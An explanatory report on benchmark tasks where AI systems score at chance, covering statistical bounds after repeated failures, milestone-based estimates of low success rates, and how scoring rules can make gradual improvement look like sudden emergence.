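# Tasks on which AI systems score at chance, and what they reveal about coming changes in capability

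## What it means for a task to be at the floor

A floor task is one on which an AI system scores no better than guessing. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and hard benchmarks usually contain some floor tasks. In 2022, for instance, the largest language models from Google and OpenAI did no better than chance at finding a checkmate in one move or solving a sudoku.

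The floor set for a given date is the set of tasks in a collection that are at the floor even for the best systems of that date. It changes as systems improve, and how it changes may indicate what AI will be able to do next. Does it shrink a few tasks at a time, or many at once? What hides progress on the tasks still in it? And can a forecaster learn anything from it that average scores don't already show?

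### Success rate and chance level

The success rate is the probability that a given system, set up in a given way, completes a given task on one attempt. If the task is a batch of similar questions, the success rate is the average probability over the batch. Testers can only estimate this rate by running the system a number of times, and luck can push their score above or below it. The definition includes the set-up because the same model can do better with another prompt, more computing time or a calculator.

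The chance level is the score that guessing earns. With k answer options it is one in k, so 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for a question with four options. When the system has to write out its own answer, the chance level is about zero. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, describes a test in which the model was given 10,000 common words spelled backwards and asked for the originals. GPT-3 got 0.44% of them right, or about 44 words, and the paper concludes that none of the models it tested could do the task. A model that copied its input would also have scored above zero, since a few words are palindromes.

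A task is a floor task for a system when the system's score cannot be distinguished from chance. The more questions a test has, the smaller the difference from chance it can detect. For example, ANLI, one of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. OpenAI used 1,500 of these three-option questions. A pure guesser's score would have a standard deviation of √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 1,500), or about 1.2 percentage points, so nearly all guessers would score between 31% and 36%. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored around 33%. Their true success rate could have been a point above chance, and this test would not have shown it.

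*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word "floor" in nearly the opposite sense. It measures the "reliability floor" of language models, meaning how consistently a model gets easy things right. Its 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, are tasks that most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average drops to 85.8% if a family counts only when the model succeeds on every repeat of every variant. These failures are occasional. Given four tries, the same five models pass all 136 families, so none of the families is a floor task for them in this report's sense.

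Humanity's Last Exam, the older exam that the title echoes, is much nearer to a floor set. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). As expected, GPT-4o scored only 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025, though the best models have since reached about 50%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Neuroscience News).

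### What an average leaves out

The average score is the mean result over all the tasks in a benchmark, or over a group of benchmarks. It is the number most people see, and it can hide the floor completely. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the best current system has a success rate of 70% on 50 of them and 0% on the other 50, for an average of 35%. Two new systems then appear.

| | First 50 tasks | Other 50 tasks | Average score | Tasks at the floor |
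|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 70% | 0% | 35% | 50 |
| System A | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50 |
| System B | 70% | 10% | 40% | 0 |

Both averages rise by five points, so no one can tell A from B by the averages alone. But A has become better at tasks that were already possible, while B can sometimes do 50 tasks that no system could do before. The difference grows with repeated attempts. With ten independent attempts at each task and some way of recognising a right answer, B would solve 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the second half, and A would still solve none of it.

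The last column of the table applies only to a tester who knows the true success rates. A tester who instead ran B ten times on each task would, on average, see it fail every time on about 17 of the 50 newly possible tasks and wrongly leave them in the floor set.

GPT-3's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, hid a task at the floor. With 32 worked examples of each task in its prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, ahead of the 69.0 of BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the tasks themselves. The average also rose steadily with model size across versions of GPT-3. But on one of the eight tasks, Word in Context, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where random guessing would get 50%, and BERT-Large scored 69.6%.

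### Compute, loss and scaling curves

A task's onset is the point at which it leaves the floor. This can be a date, a point in a single model's training, or a level of scale.

Researchers mostly measure a model's scale by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about eight times as many. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Another measure is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the largest PaLM model has 540 billion.

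A second yardstick, pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text as a result of the compute used to train it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. To find the loss, a tester takes text that the model has not seen, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages −ln p over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.6, the loss would be 0.51. A lower loss means better predictions. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

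In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this measure as a common standard for AI developers and published OpenAI's own figures. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99, GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Plotting progress against loss rather than date makes a difference because the rate at which loss falls can change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a task left the floor at a loss 0.15 below today's, it would do so in almost seven years at the old pace and in about one year at the new pace.

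Pretraining loss, however, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. A task could therefore leave the floor without a change in pretraining loss.

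A scaling curve plots performance against scale, with each model as one point. For pretraining loss, the curve is smooth over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. For some tasks, the points instead lie flat along the chance level and then turn upwards. This turn, called the onset, comes at very different scales for different tasks. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, put it above 10²² FLOPs for an arithmetic test and above 10²⁴ for Word in Context.

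### Emergence and the list of flat tasks

The standard name for this flat-then-rising pattern, emergence, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In practice, this meant that performance was near random up to some scale and well above random beyond it. Wei and colleagues traced their use of the term to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay *More Is Different* dealt with changes of quantity that turn into changes of kind. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper.

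Wei and colleagues concluded from the definition that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This is hard to deny for the score itself, since a line that is flat at chance has no slope to extend. Researchers soon disputed whether a different scoring rule would have revealed a slope.

They also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tasks for language models, by the shape of their scaling curves. Performance rose smoothly on 58 tasks. On 25 it stayed near chance until some version of GPT-3 or of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, did better, and on another 42 it stayed near chance until PaLM. No model beat chance on 45 tasks. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, in some cases because the task had too few questions. The floor set therefore contained 87 of these tasks just before PaLM and 45 just after. These counts are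 imprecise, because "near-random" had no fixed cut-off and two of the researchers classified the tasks by judgement.

The 45 flat tasks were varied. They included the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids), multistep arithmetic, program synthesis, and a test of tracking objects as people swap them. Several required text-only models to do something visual, such as recognising handwritten digits rendered in keyboard characters. Of the 13 BIG-Bench tasks labelled as visual reasoning, 8 were flat.

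The idea of watching floor tasks comes from Wei and colleagues, who described tasks that language models could not yet do as "prime candidates for future emergence". Wei later asked, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which tasks beyond the reach of current models researchers should try on future ones. But the 2022 paper did not rank the 45 such tasks it listed or date their onsets, and it allowed that some abilities might never emerge, for example on tasks very unlike anything in the training data. Programming did not stay out of reach for long. Kelly and colleagues note that by 2025 an AI system had performed at gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest.

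The sorting also showed that an onset depends on the model as well as the task. On 14 of the tasks, a middle-sized PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. That PaLM was trained with 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly less than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues could not isolate the reason, but they suggested differences in architecture and better training data, with more code and more languages.

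### The Word in Context episode

The best-known case of a misread floor is Word in Context, a task on which GPT-3 scored at chance. The model is given two sentences that share a word and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" might mean the side of a river in one sentence and a lender in the other. In a typical set-up, the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word and takes the more probable word as the answer.

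OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings of the question, and none worked well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* offers a tentative explanation. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token, and it processes each word using only the text before it. Other models of the time read in both directions or learned by repairing damaged text (a "denoising" objective). Those designs might suit tasks that require looking back and comparing two passages. The researchers thought a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would be promising to build.

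For a while the evidence supported their view. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with somewhat more compute than GPT-3, also scored at chance when given a single worked example. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a still larger model, with 530 billion parameters, that scored 51.25% with one example and 58.46% with several. Small gains on this task called for caution, because GPT-3 had scored about 55% on the development questions and then fallen back to chance on the test set.

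Every model in the GPT-3 family was at the floor on this task, although the largest was trained with about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. PaLM was still at the floor with 62 billion parameters, but the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about nine times the compute, was clearly above it when given one example. PaLM was a left-to-right model like GPT-3, without the architectural change that OpenAI's researchers had proposed.

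PaLM's above-chance score on Word in Context shows that the task did not require a new model design. A new design might still have helped, since BERT-Large, which reads in both directions, had scored 69.6% after fine-tuning at a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. The next increase in scale also won't raise every task above chance. PaLM still scored at chance on 45 BIG-Bench tasks.

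## What a run of failures does and does not rule out

PaLM's chance-level scores on 45 BIG-Bench tasks did not show how close it was to doing any of them. A system that fails every attempt at a task may be unable to do it, or it may succeed one time in fifty and have been unlucky. Bad luck becomes a less likely explanation as the number of failed attempts grows.

### The bound after n failures

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, then n independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten failures in a row would happen about 0.1% of the time at a success rate of 50%, and 35% of the time at a success rate of 10%. A tester who sees ten failures in a row can therefore rule out a 50% success rate but not a 10% one.

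By convention, testers dismiss any rate that would produce the observed failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. One of their examples is a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can conclude at 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. (For 90% confidence, 0.10 replaces 0.05 in the formula.)

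For larger n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The exact formula gives 26% after 10 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. To get the bound below 1%, a tester needs 299 failures and no successes.

Even a very long run of failures does not rule out a small chance of success. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, re-analysed data in which the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted each of 140 programming problems 10,000 times. It never solved 87 of them, but its success rate on any one of those could still be as high as 0.03%.

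The "95%" describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this system's rate lies below the bound. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability, but it needs a starting assumption about which rates are likely. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, then after ten failures there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%, so the two approaches give nearly the same bound.

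The error bars in most AI papers don't work when every attempt fails. They are based on the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured success rate and n is the number of attempts. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the error bar has no width, as if ten failures had proved that success was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that these error bars are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In its simulations of tests with 100 questions, bars that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when p̂ is zero. After ten failures, the 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to 28%.

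These bounds account only for bad luck. They assume that attempts are independent, which isn't true of a model that gives the same output every time. A faulty task or a poor prompt can also make a capable system fail any number of times.

### Small rates over many attempts

A low success rate matters more when a system can keep trying. With success rate p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The table applies the formula to the highest success rate consistent with each run of failures.

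| Failures so far | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 10 more attempts | In 100 more | In 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The 95% appears in every row because the highest plausible rate is the one at which n failures in a row had a 5% probability. At that rate, n further attempts have a 95% probability of including a success. A tester who has seen 100 failures therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of a success in the next 100 attempts. If users will make thousands of attempts, ten failures in a test are very little evidence that all of the users' attempts will fail.

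### When guessing earns points

Small success rates are much harder to detect on multiple-choice tests. When a system has to write out its answers, a single correct one is usually enough to show that its success rate isn't zero. When it chooses from four options, a small gain can be indistinguishable from lucky guessing.

Take a model with a true success rate of 27%, two points above chance. On N questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/N), or 0.433/√N. A one-sided 5% test requires a score at least 1.645 of these standard deviations above 25%, because guessers reach that line only 5% of the time. The tester also wants the 27% model to pass four times out of five, known as 80% power. For that, the line must lie 0.842 standard deviations below 27%, using the model's own standard deviation of 0.444/√N. The two distances must fit into the two-point gap:

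0.02 = (1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.444)/√N

Telling a model that scores two points above chance from one that is guessing takes about 2,900 questions. If the model is one point above chance, it takes about 11,700, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

Guessing makes a small amount of knowledge hard to detect on a multiple-choice test. With four options per question, a model that knew 2.7% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 27%, only two points above chance. If the same model had to write out its answers to 60 questions, it would have an 80% chance of getting at least one right.

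A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success rate it can detect. For GPT-3's ANLI test, this works out to about three percentage points.

### False rises among many tasks

Monitoring a floor set means testing many tasks at once, so some will seem to improve by luck. Suppose a new model is truly at chance on 200 multiple-choice tasks. With a 5% significance test on each, about 10 will appear to have risen above chance. The number will vary, but the probability of no false rises is less than 1 in 10,000.

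PaLM rose above chance on 42 of the 87 BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier models had scored at chance. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce only four or five false rises across 87 tasks, so luck can't account for most of the 42, although the sorting of tasks was informal.

The same check works for recent results. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) tested a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on 507 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. On 164 tasks, the 95% interval for the change in success rate excluded zero. If training had changed nothing, luck would have produced about 25 such tasks. But only 10 of the 98 retail tasks showed such a change, compared with about five expected from luck alone.

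One remedy is to make each test stricter. A tester with 200 tasks can divide the 5% by 200 and test each task at the 0.025% level, which keeps the chance of any false rise below 5%. Detecting the 27% model then takes more questions, about 8,800 per task. Another remedy is to retest only the tasks that seem to have risen, using fresh questions. Of 10 false rises, on average 0.5 would pass again. A model with a true rate of 27% would pass both 2,900-question tests 64% of the time.

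### Pooling tasks

Combining the results of related tasks makes small gains easier to detect. With 40 four-option tasks of 75 questions each, a single task can reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points, but all 3,000 questions together can detect a rise of two points in the average. Combining them also replaces 40 tests with one, so there is only one 5% chance of a false rise. However, the combined result doesn't show which tasks improved.

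Pooling tasks also tightens the bound after a run of failures, but again only for the average success rate. If a system fails ten times on each of 200 tasks, the 2,000 failures limit its average success rate to 0.15%. Its rate on one of the tasks could still be 26%, because 26% on one task and zero on the other 199 averages only 0.13%.

Hierarchical models estimate each task's success rate partly from its own results and partly from the results of similar tasks, a compromise between testing each task separately and pooling them all. The UK government's AI Security Institute presents one such method, HiBayES, and warns that analyses can over- or underestimate what an AI model can do if they ignore that questions are grouped into subjects and run repeatedly.

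Should a tester with a fixed budget try more tasks, or try each task more often? Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the variance of an average score from M tasks with N attempts at each:

variance = (τ² + w/N)/M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates p across tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the chance variation in a single attempt. More attempts per task reduce only the w term, but more tasks reduce both terms. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure for generalising beyond those 20 tasks.

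By the formula, an average is better measured by adding tasks than by repeating attempts at the same ones. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery for AI agents, supports this with data from nine agents. For a single agent, differences in difficulty between tasks accounted for 53% of the variance in results, and repeated attempts don't reduce that part. An estimate of an agent's average from three attempts at each of 27 tasks would therefore have 1.4 to 2 times the variance of an estimate from one attempt at each of 80 tasks.

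One attempt per task, however, is a poor way to find the floor set. Suppose a system tries 100 tasks once each and succeeds on ten. It may have a 10% success rate on every task, in which case the floor set is empty, or it may always succeed on ten tasks and never on the other 90. A second attempt at each task would help distinguish these cases, because the system would repeat only about one of its ten successes in the first case and all ten in the second.

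Singh and Singh proved more generally that pooled results from n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates (the mean, then the spread, then finer details of its shape), however many tasks there are. Predictions about more than n attempts usually depend on an assumption about the higher moments. They calculated the resulting uncertainty for four sets of results in mathematics and programming. With 16 attempts per task, the probability of still failing after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst.

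In the Qwen results, the average rose but the floor set hardly changed. Reinforcement learning raised the mean success rate in all five business settings, by 4 to 15 points. But when Milletarì and Kundu counted a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded, the models before and after training scored almost the same. On 35 of the 507 tasks, neither model succeeded once. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do.

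### Milestones and expert help

Long tasks can be too expensive to attempt hundreds of times. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced two ways to estimate a low success rate without waiting for a complete success. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests both.

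The milestone method divides a task into intermediate steps, or milestones. For each one, the tester starts the agent with all the earlier ones complete and measures how often it passes. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the success rate on the whole task. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of passing each of three milestones has a 0.1% chance of completing the task. It would probably never succeed in 100 full runs, but it would pass each milestone about ten times in 100 attempts. The typical error of the estimate falls from 0.32 percentage points with full runs to about 0.05 with milestones. The method assumes that the agent can finish the task only by passing every milestone in the given order.

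Expert best-of-N is for tasks on which an agent fails even with milestones. At each step the model generates N possible actions, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If the expert picks action number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the top action and 1/12 for the third.

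This rule is flawed because it lowers the estimate even when the agent needs no help. If the expert accepts the top action at eight steps in a row, the estimate is 1/256, or 0.4%, however easy the steps were.

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes do, so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. Five of the ten tasks appear below.

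| Task | Correct final answers in full runs | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it and edit it again | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% (45%) | 5% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

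The milestone method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order. The real rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the real rate was above the interval on seven tasks, because agents had found ways to reach the answer without going through the milestones. Expert best-of-N estimates were too low on every task and were only weakly related to the real rates.

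The program-editing task in the first row is the most relevant to floor tasks because it had the lowest success rate. The milestone method gave a rate of at most 0.3%, but GPT-3.5 got the right final answer in 3 runs out of 100. A system with a true rate of 0.3% would do that well less than 1% of the time. The estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3% when the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution to the first, instead of the model's own poor solutions. This is a single task and the models are old, but the method was least accurate on the task closest to the floor, where testers would most want to use it.

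### A clean sheet at every milestone

If an agent fails every attempt at every milestone, multiplying the measured rates gives zero, and the tester needs an upper bound again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) derives one for an agent that keeps trying and applies it to a result from Phuong and colleagues. They had tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, and both models failed all ten unguided attempts at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues had concluded that a single complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success.

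The risk over many attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need to consider is close to a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four milestones in a row, and the probability of that is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. In B attempts, each a single try at one milestone, a run of four successes could end at B − 3 points, so the probability of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.

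If the agent instead keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. With the same 40 failures in testing, the risk then stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Extra testing also helps much less. With 20 failures at each milestone, the limit rises from 10 attempts to only 19, compared with a rise from 169 to 2,427 when failures erase progress. For agents that can save their work between attempts, the limit is closer to the smaller numbers.

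Both limits assume that in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate when tested from prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their calculation does not test it. The assumption fails if the agent improves with practice, or if it reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the tester prepared.

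Multiplying the success rates of separate steps gives the wrong answer if the same hidden cause affects several of them. Suppose an agent can do both steps of a task when a certain website is online, and neither when it is offline. If the site is online 5% of the time, separate tests will show a success rate of about 5% for each step, and multiplying them gives 0.25%. The agent's real chance of completing the task is 5%, because whenever it can do one step it can do the other.

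The calculation also assumes that an agent can't complete a task without passing every milestone. Højmark and colleagues saw real success rates above the milestone method's upper limits because agents found ways around the milestones.

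## How scoring rules hide progress

Scoring rules, like small samples, can hide progress. Under exact match, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. A larger model that gets all five digits right scores one, although it improved on the smaller model by only one digit.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps researchers had called emergent were gradual improvements that the scoring rule made look sudden. They agree that large models can do tasks that small ones can't.

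### From smooth loss to a sharp rise

The argument starts from loss, which falls smoothly with scale. Suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

loss = (N/c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is negative. This is a power law: multiplying N by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor. The argument doesn't depend on this exact formula, only on a smooth fall.

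The next step turns loss into per-token accuracy, p, which is the probability that the model gives to the right token. Loss is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss), and p rises smoothly towards one as the loss falls towards zero.

Then comes the scoring rule. If the answer is L tokens long, exact match gives credit only when all L tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its success rate is

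p^L = e^(−L × loss)

A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets a whole five-token answer right 3% of the time. At 0.7 it does so 17% of the time, and at 0.9, 59%. The first 20-point gain in per-token accuracy raises the success rate by 14 points, and the second raises it by 42. One more point of per-token accuracy adds 0.3 points to the success rate at the bottom of this range and 3.3 at the top.

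The table below applies the same formulas to an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per token (nats) | Per-token accuracy | Exact match on 5 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 9% | 0.0006% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.25% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
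| 10,000 | 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 0.7 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would score zero 78% of the time. A tester would probably see scores of zero for the first two models and about 5%, 22% and 47% for the next three. The ability would seem to have appeared between the second model and the third, even though per-token accuracy had already more than tripled between the first and the second.

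The formula also shows how answer length and test size affect the onset. A 100-question test has a 95% chance of catching at least one success only when the success rate reaches about 3%. That rate requires a per-token accuracy of 0.5 for a five-token answer and 0.84 for a 20-token answer. With 10,000 questions, the accuracy needed for the 20-token answer falls to 0.67. Two testers could therefore date the onset of the same task differently if one wrote more questions. Running a very large number of attempts is one remedy.

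The 2023 paper acknowledges that tokens are not really independent, so the formula is only an approximation. It can be badly wrong when some questions are much easier than others. Suppose answers are five tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half of the questions and 40% of the tokens right on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 70%, from which the formula predicts an exact-match score of 17%, but its actual score is just over 50%. The formula explains why a smooth improvement can look sharp, but it can't reliably convert one score into the other.

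### Credit for near misses

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the model's answer has the right length, the average distance is about L(1 − p), where L is the number of tokens and p is the per-token accuracy. For five tokens, accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give average distances of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so equal gains in per-token accuracy reduce the distance by equal amounts.

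The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, which leaves nothing to multiply, so the jump in score comes from a threshold instead. The model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model gains nothing when its probability for the right one rises from 30% to 45%, but gains the whole point when it rises from 45% to 55%. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

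The Brier score has no threshold. For a question with two options, it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option, so lower is better. As that probability rises from 30% to 45% to 55%, the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20.

A threshold on each question doesn't necessarily make the average jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the score at scale s as the probability that a hidden continuous score Z exceeds a cut-off τ:

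A = P(Z > τ)

If Z varies widely from question to question, the questions cross the cut-off at different scales and the average rises gradually. The average jumps only when many questions cross at about the same scale.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on arithmetic, the best-known example of emergence. They had four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

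In another experiment, they kept exact match but wrote more test questions. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, including the smallest. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. So at least some of the earlier zeros were small success rates that the tests could not detect.

This is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because it comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest.

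Schaeffer and colleagues also checked more widely which scoring rules produced jumps in BIG-Bench. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance across model sizes by a typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Scores of 0, 11, 22, 33 and 44 rise by 44 in total, with a typical step of 11, so the emergence score is 4. If the scores are instead 0, 1, 2, 3 and 44, the total rise is the same but the typical step is 1, which gives an emergence score of 44.

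At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence by this measure. Only 4 rules appeared in Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used one of those two rules. If most did, then most emergent cases would involve them even if the rules had nothing to do with emergence. A more direct test is to change the rule while keeping the task and the model the same. The researchers did this for LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

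Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in the scores of image models, where nobody had reported emergence. One experiment used small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters more accurately as they grew, and the improvement was steady. It looked sudden when a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

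These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump in scores without a jump in the underlying ability, but not that scoring rules created all the jumps in language models. The researchers became more cautious about that broader claim between versions of their paper. The May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The version published at the NeurIPS conference that year called it possibly responsible for some of them, and added that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly.

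### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022, before the Stanford paper. They accepted that exact match could make a series of small improvements look like emergence, but called the explanation incomplete because scores on many classification tasks also jump. On those tasks the model picks one of a few options, so it has no long answer to get wrong. The Stanford researchers answer this objection by pointing to the threshold in multiple-choice scoring.

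Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, loss fell as the models got larger, even among models that scored near chance, so the small models were changing in ways that the main score did not record. But the researchers found nothing in the loss to predict the model size at which the score would jump.

On the three of the six tasks in which the model writes its own answer, the loss itself had an "elbow" at the scale where the score began to rise sharply. Wei later singled out one of them, transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, as having a large kink in its loss. This is a problem for the first step of the Stanford argument. Pretraining loss averages over a huge variety of text, and it can fall smoothly while the loss on one task bends.

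The loss was misleading in a different way on the other three tasks, which were multiple-choice. As the models grew, they at first gave higher log-probabilities to right and wrong options alike. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model gives the right option 99% on one question and 1% on another. Its average loss is 2.3 nats. A larger model gives the right option 51% on one and 49% on the other, for a loss of 0.69. The loss has fallen by 70% because the larger model's probabilities are less extreme, but both models get one question out of two right. On the real tasks, accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the log-probabilities of right and wrong options began to diverge.

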